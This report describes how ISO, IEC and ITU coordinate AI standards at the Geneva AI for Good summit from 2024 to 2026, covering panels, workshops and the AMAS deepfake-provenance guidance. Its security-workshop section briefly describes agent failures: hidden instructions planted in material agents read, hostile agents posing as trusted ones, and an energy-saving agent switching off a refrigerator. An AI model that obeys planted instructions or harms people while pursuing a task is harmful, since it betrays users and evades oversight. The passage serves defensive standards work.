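# How ISO, IEC and ITU use the AI for Good Global Summit to coordinate AI standards

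## The three standards bodies, the summit and what a summit can decide

The AI for Good Global Summit is a conference on artificial intelligence that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, holds each year in Geneva. Since 2024, ITU and two other standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have used it to coordinate their work on AI standards. A standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The three bodies have held joint sessions at the summit and launched two projects there, one on deepfakes and media authenticity, the other a searchable catalogue of AI standards.

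Many organisations write AI standards, and people choosing among them often cannot tell which ones apply. Sergio Mujica, the head of ISO, made this point on a panel at the 2024 summit, according to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024). He called the field very crowded and argued that users want a solution to their problem and care little about whose logo is on it.

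### ISO, IEC and ITU

ITU was founded in 1865, IEC in 1906 and ISO in 1947. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom. The Geneva Internet Platform, an information service on digital policy, counts about 170 of them. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology and also works through national members. The platform's *International Electrotechnical Commission* puts its reach at over 170 countries and more than 20,000 experts. IEC also runs four systems for testing and certifying products, though its chief executive, Philippe Metzger, said on the 2024 panel that its experts had no ready method yet for products that use AI.

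ITU's members are states, so governments represent their countries there directly, while at ISO and IEC each country's standards body holds its seat. Companies can join ITU's telecommunication standardization sector, ITU-T, as Sector Members, and both states and Sector Members can take part in approving standards.

ISO and IEC work together on AI in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. SC 42 writes AI standards meant for any industry. They include a vocabulary of AI terms (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) and a management standard for assigning responsibility for an organisation's AI systems (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023). Metzger listed SC 42's main areas of work as trustworthiness, sustainability, functional safety and data quality.

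ITU-T's AI standards deal more with networks and media, such as managing telecom networks, compressing video and sound, and saving energy in data centres. Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU-T's secretariat, told the same panel that ITU had published over 100 AI standards and was developing around 120 more.

The bodies' responsibilities overlap. For example, a standard for AI inside a phone network is both a telecom standard and an AI standard. ITU has a formal liaison with SC 42, which lets it propose new work there but not vote on the proposal.

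### The World Standards Cooperation

ISO, IEC and ITU set up the World Standards Cooperation (WSC) in 2001. According to ITU's *World Standards Cooperation*, the WSC aims to strengthen the voluntary, consensus-based standards system, promote the use of international standards and settle open questions about technical cooperation between the three bodies. It has run workshops and training, and it promotes standards in other forums.

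The WSC publishes no standards under its own name. Its *International Standards & trade agreements* (2018) describes the three organisations as the developers of the standards, working together under the WSC's banner. A project described in summit news as "under the WSC" therefore has the alliance's backing, but any resulting standard still has to go through the procedures of ISO, IEC or ITU.

ITU sets out four levels for resolving a dispute between two committees whose work overlaps. The committees' officers try first. If they can't settle it, the dispute goes to the secretaries of the organisations' technical boards, then to the boards' chairs, and finally to the heads of the organisations.

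### From proposal to adopted standard

ISO and IEC now share a single rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. A letter from ISO (2026) to its members gave 5 October 2026 as the date on which the new edition takes force. Projects that began around the summits of 2024 to 2026 therefore started under earlier editions, with some different thresholds but much the same sequence. In the new edition, from ISO/IEC (2026), a standard written from scratch goes through these stages:

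1. **Proposal.** A national body, a committee, a liaison organisation or a chief executive, among others, proposes a new piece of work. The participating members of the relevant committee vote on it by correspondence, over 12 weeks by default and eight at the least. It passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five members, depending on the committee's size, commit experts to the job.
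2. **Drafting.** A working group writes a draft. Its members, as ISO explains, act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
3. **Committee comment.** Committee members have eight to 16 weeks to comment, and the drafters revise until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not mean unanimity, and no member holds a veto. The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree.
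4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Approval.** National bodies vote once more, over six weeks and with the same thresholds. The text goes straight to publication without this vote if it passed the enquiry and needs no technical changes.
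6. **Publication.** The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks.

The voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks on the default timings, or 20 weeks on the shortest route, which has a quick proposal vote, no committee stage and no final vote. Neither figure includes drafting time. If a project has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, the central office cancels it, unless the committee has obtained the single extension allowed, of up to 12 months.

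ITU-T's final approval stage is faster. Its experts work in study groups, and when a study group or one of its working parties considers a draft mature, it gives its "consent", which opens the final review. According to ITU's *Standards approval*, members then have four weeks, known as the Last Call, to comment. If they send only editorial corrections or nothing at all, the text is approved. Otherwise the experts revise it and members get another three weeks. If comments still come in, the draft goes to the next study group meeting. ITU says approval takes two months on average and about five weeks at minimum, not counting drafting. Under the rule in ITU (2023), texts with policy or regulatory implications go through a separate, traditional approval process, which could well apply to some AI texts.

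A summit session cannot adopt a standard under ISO/IEC or ITU rules. National bodies vote on standards at ISO and IEC, and the membership votes at ITU, in both cases over several weeks. Attending the summit gives no one a vote, however senior, and even the chief executive of ISO can only propose a project. An ITU study group meeting in Geneva during the summit might approve a text left over from an earlier review, but the study group would make that decision under its own rules.

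The one near-exception is the International Workshop Agreement, a document that ISO and IEC can publish once a workshop's registered participants agree on it, without a later vote by national bodies. In principle, a summit workshop could produce one. A technical management board would have to approve the proposal, and the organisers would have to announce the workshop at least 90 days ahead. The agreement would not be an International Standard, and it would lapse after six years at most unless ISO or IEC turned it into another kind of document.

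### Three degrees of cooperation

A summit cannot adopt standards. Mujica said in 2024 that what the three bodies can do together depends on the topic, and Digital Watch records three levels of ambition for joint work.

The first is exchange of information. A July 2026 coordination list from ISO (2026) sets out proposed new work, from plastic pipes to flight controls for electric aircraft, so that the other organisations can spot overlaps. A standing group, the Standardization Programme Coordination Group (SPCG), does the same for whole new fields of activity. According to SPCG slides, each of the three technical boards sends five representatives to it.

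According to the group's annual report, in ITU (2025), it had reviewed 79 proposals by January 2025. More than one organisation took an interest in 53 of them, the group made 39 recommendations, and the boards took up 22. The report calls that last number low and explains that some proposals stall or end up inside existing structures. Two recent proposals, both from ITU, concerned AI. The first was about building AI into telecom networks, and the group pointed ITU to SC 42 and another joint ISO and IEC subcommittee. The second, on AI watermarking and authentic media, led to the joint collaboration now known as AMAS.

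The second degree is interoperability or mutual recognition. Two organisations keep their separate standards but either make sure that products built to the two standards work together or accept each other's standard as good enough. Mujica gave no example of this.

The third is a jointly written standard, "one single solution" in Mujica's words, which could carry all three logos. Mujica's example was High Efficiency Video Coding, the compression standard better known as H.265. In 2010 video experts from ITU-T and from the Moving Picture Experts Group, which works under ISO and IEC, formed a single team. ITU says their goal was to halve the data rate that high-quality video needed under H.264, the best standard at the time. Fraunhofer HHI's *High Efficiency Video Coding Standard* dates work on the first version from April 2010 to April 2013.

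Although one team wrote the text, it went through separate approval procedures at ITU and at ISO and IEC. It reached the committee stage at ISO and IEC in February 2012, according to ITU's *High Efficiency Video Coding (HEVC) achieves first formal milestone toward completion* (2012). Lightwave's *ITU Group Approves HEVC* (2013) reports that ITU's study group gave its consent in January 2013, and ITU's work programme lists the approval on 13 April 2013. The same text has two numbers, ITU-T H.265 and ISO/IEC 23008-2, and neither number includes the WSC's name. A 2013 ITU press release named Broadcom, Ericsson and Qualcomm among the companies that had shown working versions before the approval process was finished.

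H.265 is a favourable example of joint work because it had a measurable target, half the data rate, and the organisations had already produced its predecessor, H.264, together. "Trustworthy AI" has no target that clear. Mujica also counted it as a success when the organisations avoid writing duplicate standards because they talked first. This is plausible, but the number of duplicates avoided is very hard to count.

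### Who owns the summit

ITU started AI for Good with other UN agencies in 2017 (Onoe, 2024, *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world*). The first summit took place in Geneva that June. The event moved online during the pandemic and returned to Geneva in 2023. ITU organises it with other UN agencies, and the Swiss government co-convenes it.

ISO and IEC therefore take part in the summit as partners rather than owners. An ITU announcement there, even one about standards, is not automatically a joint position of the three bodies. The three jointly own a separate event, the International AI Standards Summit, which they first held in New Delhi in October 2024.

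The summit contributed to ITU's own standards work well before the joint sessions. Discussions at the 2017 summit led to an ITU focus group on machine learning in 5G networks. A focus group is a temporary body that does preparatory work for standards. An ITU study group later adopted several standards based on the focus group's output, including Y.3172, through the ordinary procedure outside the summit. This is probably the best early example of how a summit can lead to a standard.

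The earliest known joint session of ISO, IEC and ITU at the summit was the panel of 29 May 2024 at which Mujica spoke, though earlier ones may have left little trace. The three bodies were already meeting in 2023. The WSC met at ITU's headquarters in February, and the coordination group held a joint webinar in July, the same month as that year's summit, but there is no evidence that either was connected to the summit.

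### A scale for reading summit announcements

Press releases use "launch" for almost anything. It helps to sort what comes out of a summit by what exists once the hall is empty:

| Step | What exists afterwards | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Words on a stage or in a press release | Who spoke, and for which organisation |
| Working group | People with a shared task | Who convenes it, who belongs to it, whether it has met since |
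| Guidance paper | A published text that explains or advises | Who wrote it, and whether any organisation's members voted on it |
| Shared tool | Something outsiders can use, such as a database | Whether it works, how complete it is, who keeps it current |
| Adopted standard | A numbered document that members approved | Its number, its date and its status in the publisher's catalogue |

Mujica's three degrees were a statement, AMAS was a working group when ITU announced it in 2024, the catalogue of AI standards is a shared tool, and H.265 is an adopted standard. Some documents don't fit neatly into one of these categories. For example, ISO and IEC also publish Technical Specifications for subjects still in development, which have an official number and need a two-thirds vote but are not International Standards.

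The table orders outputs by how much an outsider can rely on them. A project does not have to pass through every stage, and a good database may never become a standard or need to. The order also does not show who produced an output. A guidance paper can come from all three organisations, from ITU alone or from a few volunteers working under a joint name, so readers need to check the name on the cover as well as the row in the table.

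## Convening the sessions: speakers, workshops and themes from 2024 to 2026

The half-hour joint panel on 29 May 2024, where Mujica described his three levels of cooperation, came at the end of the summit's AI Governance Day. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardization secretariat, moderated. Metzger spoke for IEC, Mujica for ISO and Onoe for ITU. By July 2025 the standards programme had grown to include its own day, a roundtable of 100 people and 13 workshops, though the arguments presented had changed much less.

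### 2024: a panel and a roundtable

On the 2024 panel, Onoe mainly argued that policy sets rules and standards supply the tools for upholding them. For example, a law may require privacy, and a security standard lists controls that protect it. Metzger added that regulators take a close interest in voluntary standards. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he said that at least 80 percent of the standards in IEC's field in Europe are IEC standards or derive from them.

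Mujica defended the time it takes to develop standards. He said he could hire two or three experts and have a new standard in two weeks, but it would lack the consensus and the participation of developing countries that make others willing to use it. On this view, most of the time goes into reaching agreement rather than writing, so better drafting tools would save only part of it.

Near the end, Onoe spoke of "unified frameworks" for developing AI standards. Just before that phrase, the machine-made transcript has "I see ITU collaborate", which is probably a garbled "IEC, ISO, ITU". He probably did not mean a particular document, because the phrase does not appear in ITU's written account of the next day's roundtable, where he spoke again, and the joint work that followed took the form of separate projects. Jamoussi then asked the three for a yes or no on whether they could reassure governments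 that the World Standards Cooperation was coordinating AI standards, and the reply was "Of course, of course."

The roundtable on 30 May was ITU's own event, although Mujica and Metzger both spoke. Jamoussi chaired it with Ahmed Riad of Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker. ITU's *AI Standardization Roundtable Report* (2024) gives the number of speakers as 17, but its list has 17 organisations and 19 names. Besides ISO, IEC and ITU, they were:

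- the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards
- the World Internet Conference and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute
- five companies: Huawei, Nokia, Cisco, Turkcell and Red Hat
- officials from Switzerland, the United States, India and Uruguay
- the UN's environment and industrial development agencies

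Most of them favoured international cooperation but wanted different things from it. Turkcell's chief executive asked for standards flexible enough not to hold back innovation. The Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider, wanted existing mechanisms, including the World Standards Cooperation, to handle harmonisation, and he wanted to keep politics out of technical discussions. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT called for putting AI standards into use faster worldwide and for rules that respect cultural differences. Red Hat's Karim Rabie asked for clear definitions of AI terms, which Mujica had named the day before as one of the biggest contributions standards could make.

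Metzger said that the joint ISO and IEC committee had 800 experts and that the two organisations had over 40 AI projects under way. Karen McCabe of IEEE said that her organisation had about 150 AI standards and conceded that technology often outpaces them.

Onoe told the roundtable that sound governance needs civil society alongside government, industry and academia. The speaker list included no rights group or consumer organisation.

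### The panel of 11 July 2025

The 2025 summit ran from 8 to 11 July at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. ITU organised the main day of the International AI Standards Exchange, 11 July, with ISO and IEC. Jamoussi again moderated the central panel, which launched the AI Standards Exchange Database. The speakers were Onoe, Metzger, ISO's president Sung Hwan Cho, IEEE's president Kathleen Kramer, Paul Gaskell of the UK's technology ministry, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies.

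Gill said the usual cycle for developing standards is "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Like Mujica a year earlier, he found the number of standards confusing. He wanted the organisations to work more closely with each other and with national and regional bodies, but he opposed centralising the work because nobody yet knows how the field will develop.

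The replies were friendly but did not really address the point. Onoe said the bodies had created new forms of collaboration so that standards would keep up. Metzger said they could not "break things" and had to keep consensus and one vote per member. Kramer described an IEEE project that had 300 collaborators for its first draft and, she thought, about 2,000 later. She argued that work on that scale produces texts that still apply years afterwards.

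Kramer's answer is the best of the three, but it suits some standards better than others. A standard on assigning responsibility for an AI system may well last eight years, while a test of what the systems can do probably won't. Closer cooperation can keep two committees from duplicating each other's work, but it does not shorten a 12-week ballot, and nobody on the panel proposed changing the voting rules.

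On inclusion, Cho said that SC 42 had more than 60 participating members and that over a third of them came from developing countries. These figures measure membership, but a country can be a member without sending experts or writing any of the text. Mujica had made a similar distinction in 2024, when he said that inviting developing countries was not enough and that organisations had to engage them actively.

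Cho and Gill both argued that AI standards should deal with effects on society as well as with technology. Metzger agreed, and said the bodies would "ultimately" have to answer for real outcomes. (The transcript prints this answer under Gaskell's name, but Jamoussi had called on Metzger and thanked him afterwards.)

### The roundtable of 100 leaders

The same programme included "From principles to practice", a roundtable for 100 leaders from governments, standards bodies and companies. After remarks from ITU, ISO and IEC, three industry speakers gave short talks: Sasha Rubel of Amazon Web Services, Xiao Ran of Huawei and Hatem Dowidar, who runs the telecom group e&. The participants then discussed five questions. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) summarises the answers without attributing them, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view.

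| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| How can standards link AI principles to legal compliance? | Settle definitions, which differ between EU and US state laws; bring regulators in early |
| Which risks should come first? | Deepfakes and misinformation, data security and quality, unreliable systems, cyberattacks |
| How can AI systems work together across borders without undermining national regulation? | Keep shared standards voluntary and mainly technical, and respect national laws |
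| How can standards support inclusive, sustainable development? | Measure bias and energy use; define interfaces that connect small firms to large AI platforms; include the Global South in the drafting |
| Who should do what to speed up trusted standards? | Involve government, industry, academia, civil society and users, with clear roles and practical checklists |

Some participants were more sceptical about the roundtable's title. They pointed out that AI principles often require things, such as explainability, that the technology cannot yet deliver, and asked how a standard could close that gap. A standard can define "explainable" and specify what developers must document, but it cannot supply a method of explanation that researchers have not found. Others cited cookie consent banners, where ordinary business practice fits poorly with the aims of European privacy law.

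The answer on sovereignty is reasonable in principle because a country can decline a voluntary standard, but declining is harder once customers and foreign regulators expect compliance. Metzger's figure for Europe suggests how common that expectation is. National sovereignty therefore depends partly on who helps draft the standards. Participants also noted that cross-border cloud services already strain national control, with or without standards.

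### The workshops, and the trouble with testing AI

ITU lists 13 thematic workshops between 8 and 11 July 2025. Two dealt with testing, and the others covered agriculture, health, disaster management, energy and the environment, countries' readiness for AI, communication networks, authentic media, connected cars, AI on local devices, AI security, and women in AI and standards. Not all were joint work of the three bodies. For example, ITU ran the health workshop with two other UN agencies, and one of its study groups organised the security workshop.

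The first testing workshop covered how to tell whether an AI system is good enough to use. ITU illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary car dealer who answers questions about speed, safety and running costs by saying that the car is wonderful, without giving any numbers. Companies buying AI have much the same problem, because they need to know how well a whole product works, such as a chatbot that handles insurance claims, but the available measurements usually describe the underlying model. The proposed remedy was a "quality index" for each type of use, with separate indicators for different aspects of performance.

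A Berkeley team described its research on ways of attacking large language models. The Dutch research organisation TNO reported that it had found few openly available tools for assessing AI security and was developing a framework for the Dutch government. Atlas Computing presented a more ambitious idea, in which AI chips would enforce safety rules directly. Several parties could agree to update the rules through a secure channel, without changing the hardware. Nobody presented this research concept as ready to standardise.

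The workshop identified several gaps:

- ISO, ITU, IEEE, the OECD and the US standards institute NIST all define terms for risk and evidence, but their vocabularies only partly overlap, which makes test results hard to compare.
- Most benchmarks measure accuracy or speed. Few cover rare but dangerous situations, long-term planning or influence on people.
- Laboratories run deeper safety tests under protocols that rarely fit together.
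- Developers update models weekly, so an annual certificate soon describes a system that no longer exists.
- Japan and the UK had jointly tested whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Countries' different risk thresholds can complicate joint tests like this.

The weekly updates are the hardest of these for standards bodies to handle. A standard that specifies how to test could still apply after each update, provided that someone reruns the tests. Some groups were already trying continuous audits, but the organisations that produced the audit data seldom shared it.

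An "open dialogue" on 9 July continued the discussion in three groups. The group on capacity found that access to AI models, which outsiders need to test them thoroughly, was limited and unequal. The group on standards proposed technical reports mapping existing testing standards. It also proposed preparatory work, perhaps in an ITU focus group. The group on institutions wanted more agile governance and clear roles, so that organisations would not duplicate each other's work.

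The participants agreed only to continue their discussions. The technical reports remained proposals, with no author or deadline. On the scale for judging summit outputs, this ranks below a working group.

### Who is this agent, and who sent it?

The security workshop came closer to a work plan. ITU-T's Study Group 17, which handles security, organised it around AI agents, which are systems that combine a language model with ordinary code so that the model can use tools and take actions. One presenter proposed that the model should make the judgements, while the code should apply fixed rules and hold passwords, permissions and encryption keys where the model cannot access them.

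Speakers described many ways agents can fail. An agent told to save energy might switch off the refrigerator. An attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads, or make a hostile agent pass for a trusted one. Attackers can also flood human supervisors with requests until they approve things without looking. Even without an attack, agents can produce work faster than any responsible person can check it.

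One suggestion was to treat agents as regulated contractors rather than employees. The person in charge would define in advance what counts as safe, using an auditable model of the system in which the agent acts, and the agent would have to supply evidence that its actions comply. Engineers already assess bridges in roughly this way, with physical models, load limits and design files. The approach should work well for tax rules or building codes, which are precise enough to write down, and less well for a request like "sort out my inbox".

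Participants in the session on identity discussed how a website or another agent can tell whom an agent represents and what it may do. People sometimes delegate to an agent by sharing a password, which gives it full access to the account. They preferred permissions that are limited in scope, traceable and easy to withdraw. Such permissions are harder to manage when a task passes through a chain of agents, because each step can spread them further. The participants also proposed "agent cards", which would securely record an agent's origin and capabilities.

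Participants disagreed about timing. Some wanted to start a formal standards process immediately, and others wanted to let competing designs develop first. The keynote speaker used a framework that sorts problems into chaotic, complex, complicated and clear, in which standards are premature for chaotic problems and somewhat early for complex ones. The speaker placed AI agents between chaotic and complex, but also concluded that it's the right time to start on security standards for multi-agent systems. These positions are consistent only if "start" means agreeing on concepts and requirements. Participants described the task in those terms when they compared it with the layered model for computer networks that ITU standardised about 40 years ago.

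Study Group 17 left with plans to discuss new work at its meeting of 3 to 11 December 2025 and to publish two technical reports afterwards, one on its strategy for AI security and one on how to evaluate AI security. It also planned a workshop on digital identity in spring 2026 and a second AI security workshop for that year's summit. The strategy aims partly to coordinate with other organisations and partly to make the study group a leading actor in AI security standards, and these aims can conflict.

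### From Geneva to the Seoul Statement

ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement at their International AI Standards Summit in December 2025. In it, they committed to consider social as well as technical questions when developing standards, to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other, to strengthen an inclusive community around standards, and to work with governments and companies on capacity building.

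All four themes had come up in Geneva. On the July panel, Gill, Cho and Metzger had argued for the first theme. Speakers at the 2025 roundtable had said that trust in AI requires standards that uphold human rights, and some participants had wanted to base AI governance on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Mujica had pressed for inclusion in 2024 and Cho in 2025. Cho, Metzger and one of the groups on testing had called for capacity building.

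The summit did not necessarily produce the Statement, because the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, had already called on standards bodies to collaborate on interoperable AI standards, as ITU's *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* notes. The sessions probably helped the three organisations agree on a common language. Gill's complaint about speed, the most specific criticism on the July panel, did not become one of the four commitments.

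### 2026: more ITU, less visible joint work

The 2026 summit ran from 7 to 10 July. Together with a parallel UN forum on digital development, it drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Onoe's *AI for Good 2026* (2026) describes an opening roundtable where ministers, industry leaders and academics discussed how countries at every level of development can benefit from trusted AI. Onoe argued there that open standards leave countries free to choose their suppliers and partners, which is a more modest idea of sovereignty than building everything at home.

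The discussion of testing continued. ITU's published programme includes an afternoon workshop on testing the most advanced AI systems, with Jamoussi, researchers from the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held a full-day event on governance and evolving standards, partly in closed session.

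ISO and IEC were much less visible in 2026 than in 2025. The programme lists an IEC communications officer for a session on AI's electricity use. ITU's closing press release mentions neither organisation, and Onoe's account names them only as contributors to the shared database. Neither text reports a new joint launch by the three. In a briefing for member states that year, ITU labelled the media authenticity collaboration and the Standards Exchange as joint work with ISO and IEC, and the AI focus groups as ITU-T's own.

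The main standards announcement, a new focus group on agentic AI, was therefore ITU's alone. The group will develop frameworks for trusted digital identity and for keeping agents' behaviour accountable throughout their lifecycle. The 2025 security workshop covered the same subject. Like any focus group, it can only do preparatory work.

ITU also appears to have produced a successor to its 2025 standards report. ITU's *Reports and Publications* lists an undated volume, *From principles to practice: Standards for interoperable and inclusive AI*, whose summary closely matches Onoe's account of the 2026 summit. The title reuses the name of the 2025 roundtable.

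### Who gets to write the rules

In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the strongest objections to the 2026 summit. One concerned the influence of Chinese companies and institutions, which were prominent across the standards programme. Stokel-Walker's concern is that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. CAICT was leading an effort to turn an ITU standard for benchmarking AI models, adopted in March 2025, into a testing system. Huawei and China Mobile backed the focus group on agents, along with the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments. A second new focus group, on robots and other embodied AI, had Chinese leadership and was to meet next in Hangzhou.

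Arnaud Taddei of the US company Broadcom, who chairs Study Group 17, said on stage that the imbalance arises because Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while China has planned and organised its participation. If he is right, the imbalance comes at least partly from who attends, and other countries could correct it. The bodies usually reply that they decide by consensus and hear every voice. That is true, but it protects members less when topics are chosen and first drafts written, by the people with the time and money to attend, than when a text comes up for approval.

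Civil society objected to being left out of a commission that ITU launched during the summit. The commission had more than 40 members, all heads of state, UN leaders or company executives, and none from civil society or academia. The objection came in an open letter to ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed it, said that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. The campaign group Access Now announced a rival meeting called "Not AI for Good".

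The commission does not write standards, so this is not direct evidence about the committees of ISO, IEC or ITU. But the standards sessions followed a similar pattern. No rights or consumer group was on the speaker list in 2024, and none sat on the main panel in 2025. The 2026 programme was better in places. Its day on governance and standards included people from the Center for Humane Technology and from CDAC Network, which campaigns on communication rights.

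Metzger said in 2026 that a more fragmented world had made consensus "much more difficult" to reach. Jamoussi was more hopeful about the same politics, calling standards the most practical place to start cooperating on AI governance. They could both be right, since governments that won't sign a treaty may still agree on how to identify an AI agent. But Onoe warned that agents were moving very fast and that standards needed to keep pace.

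## From a workshop to joint guidance on deepfakes and authentic media

The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) began with a decision at an ITU workshop on 31 May 2024, the day after that year's standards roundtable. By July 2026 it had published four papers, and young researchers in its programme had built a tool for checking suspicious pictures on WhatsApp. AMAS is the fullest example of continuing joint work by ISO, IEC and ITU that came out of a summit session, although that work has been guidance rather than standards.

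### The workshop of 31 May 2024

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024), the workshop's report, opens with a forecast that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2025, which it attributes only to "experts". Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, was more careful, saying that the number of known deepfakes was not yet that high, but that each one took a lot of time to analyse and that people also dismissed genuine footage as fake. On this account, journalists need ways to authenticate real material as much as ways to detect fakes.

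The speakers found gaps in most of the available remedies. Detection tools did badly on fakes made by methods missing from their training data. Li Wenyu of CAICT, the Chinese research institute, saw room for ITU standards on test datasets and detection techniques. Companies that record where media came from needed common formats so that their tools would work together. Panellists said that EU law lets copyright holders opt out of AI training, but that the mechanisms did not seem to work in practice yet. Helena Leurent, head of Consumers International, said that consumers have no access to detection tools. She wanted clear labels on AI-generated content and did not want the burden of proof to fall on consumers.

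In the last session, the deputy heads of ISO and IEC joined Jamoussi of ITU and speakers from Microsoft, Adobe and others. They agreed to set up a collaboration that ITU would convene under the World Standards Cooperation. The collaboration also grew out of an ITU proposal on the same subject, which went through the three bodies' coordination group.

### Who belongs to AMAS and what it can do

AMAS aims to give standards bodies a forum, map existing standards, find gaps, and support government policy, including on privacy and the rights of authors and consumers. It divides the work into technical activities, communication and policy. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* lists an ISO official as head of the policy work and an IEC official as head of communication. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi of the Swiss university EPFL co-lead the technical work.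 The chair is Alessandra Sala, who runs AI and data science at the stock image company Shutterstock and moderated two of the workshop's sessions.

Under ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, AMAS decides by consensus, and its officers serve renewable two-year terms. ITU was to help run the secretariat for the first year, after which the role would rotate among ISO, IEC and ITU. AMAS can map, recommend and advise, but it has no procedure for adopting a standard.

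Sala (2025), in *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity*, gives the fullest list of participants:

- companies: Adobe, Microsoft, Shutterstock, DataTrails and Deep Media
- standards and industry groups: the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Content Authenticity Initiative and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA)
- research institutes: Germany's Fraunhofer, EPFL and CAICT, which Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat* notes is run by a Chinese ministry
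- civil society: WITNESS

The list includes no social media company, even though platforms decide whether to keep information about a picture's origin when someone uploads it. TikTok did speak at the AMAS workshop during the 2025 summit, where it described its work with more than 20 fact-checking partners.

In 2024, ITU said that governments and companies could join, but the terms of reference limit participation to standards organisations and industry consortia. WITNESS takes part and is neither, so membership seems to be broader in practice than the terms allow.

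### A map of 34 standards

AMAS published its first two papers, one technical and one on policy, on 11 July 2025, according to a press release in EEJournal (2025). In *UN report urges stronger measures to detect AI-driven deepfakes*, Reuters attributed a report released that day to ITU. The secretariats of ISO, IEC and ITU produced both AMAS papers jointly. According to the papers' disclaimers, the views are the authors' own and neither paper went through formal approval as a standard.

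The technical paper, which is also available in a bilingual edition as the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, has 34 numbered entries in five overlapping clusters:

| Cluster | What the entries cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Records of where a file came from and how it changed | C2PA's Content Credentials; PROV, a general model for describing a file's history |
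| Trust and authenticity | Ways to check that a file is genuine and unaltered | JPEG Trust; H.MMAUTH, an ITU draft on signing video streams |
| Asset identifiers | Unique codes for files | The International Standard Content Code, ISO 24138 |
| Rights declarations | Statements of who owns a file and how others may use it, including opt-outs from AI training | robots.txt; ai.txt |
| Watermarking | Marks, usually hidden, in pictures or sound | IEEE P3361, a draft method for testing how well watermarks survive changes |

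ITU's summit report gives totals of "over 35" standards and six categories but lists only five of the categories. The sixth is probably the "Other" column in the paper's chart, which has three entries on data and credible websites.

C2PA's specification and JPEG Trust are the most important entries for photographs. C2PA specifies a format called Content Credentials, which attaches a signed history to a file. JPEG Trust, whose first part is ISO/IEC 21617-1, puts "trust indicators" into the file and lets users set a trust profile that defines which indicators matter. For example, a newsroom could insist on a complete editing history, while an online shop might only need to know who owns the picture.

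In July 2025, 22 of the 34 entries were published, nine were in progress and three had just begun. Fifteen came from ISO, IEC or ITU, alone or together, and the rest from groups such as IETF, IEEE and Google's Chrome team. This breadth is useful because a reader who searched only the three bodies' catalogues would miss more than half of the entries.

The paper is weaker as an analysis. One entry is a 2012 review article about watermarks in medical images rather than a standard. Several descriptions, even that of a draft on testing watermarks, end with the same sentence about content being easy to identify and retrieve. AMAS had set out to find gaps and analyse how widely industry uses each standard, but the paper names no specific missing standard and gives no adoption figures. The conclusion calls more generally for harmonising overlapping standards and exploring new watermarking techniques.

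Detection has no cluster of its own, although the 2024 workshop had "Detecting deepfakes" in its title. The main entry on detection is H.VADS, an unfinished ITU draft with criteria for assessing services that detect fake video.

The first part of JPEG Trust is the only entry that appears in all five clusters. Ebrahimi chairs the committee that produced it, and Rosenthol had presented C2PA's specification at the workshop. This involvement made them obvious choices to lead the mapping, but it also meant they were not neutral judges of it.

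### One photograph, from camera to fact-checker

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Someone uses an AI editor to remove a person from it, then posts it on a platform that strips metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file. A journalist finds the picture and wants to know whether it is genuine.

The camera supports Content Credentials, so it records the time and the device. It also calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the exact image data, and signs the whole record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the picture or its record has changed.

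If the AI editor supports the format too, it records the use of AI in a second signed entry linked to the first. It may also hide a watermark in the pixels and store a fingerprint in an outside database. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the picture's appearance, and unlike a hash, it can still match after small changes. If the editor does not support Content Credentials, the camera's hash no longer matches the edited picture, so a checker can see that something changed but not what.

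When a platform strips a picture's metadata, the signed history disappears from the file. A journalist can't then conclude that the picture is fake, because many genuine pictures have no signed history. ITU's 2024 summary calls Content Credentials "tamperproof", which is too strong because people can remove them, even though they can't alter them without leaving evidence.

Signed provenance can also fail even when nobody removes it. The financial company Ant Group explained at the 2025 workshop that attackers hack cameras during online identity checks and insert a fake face. If someone deceived a signing camera in the same way, or photographed a fake on a screen, the camera would put a valid signature on a misleading picture.

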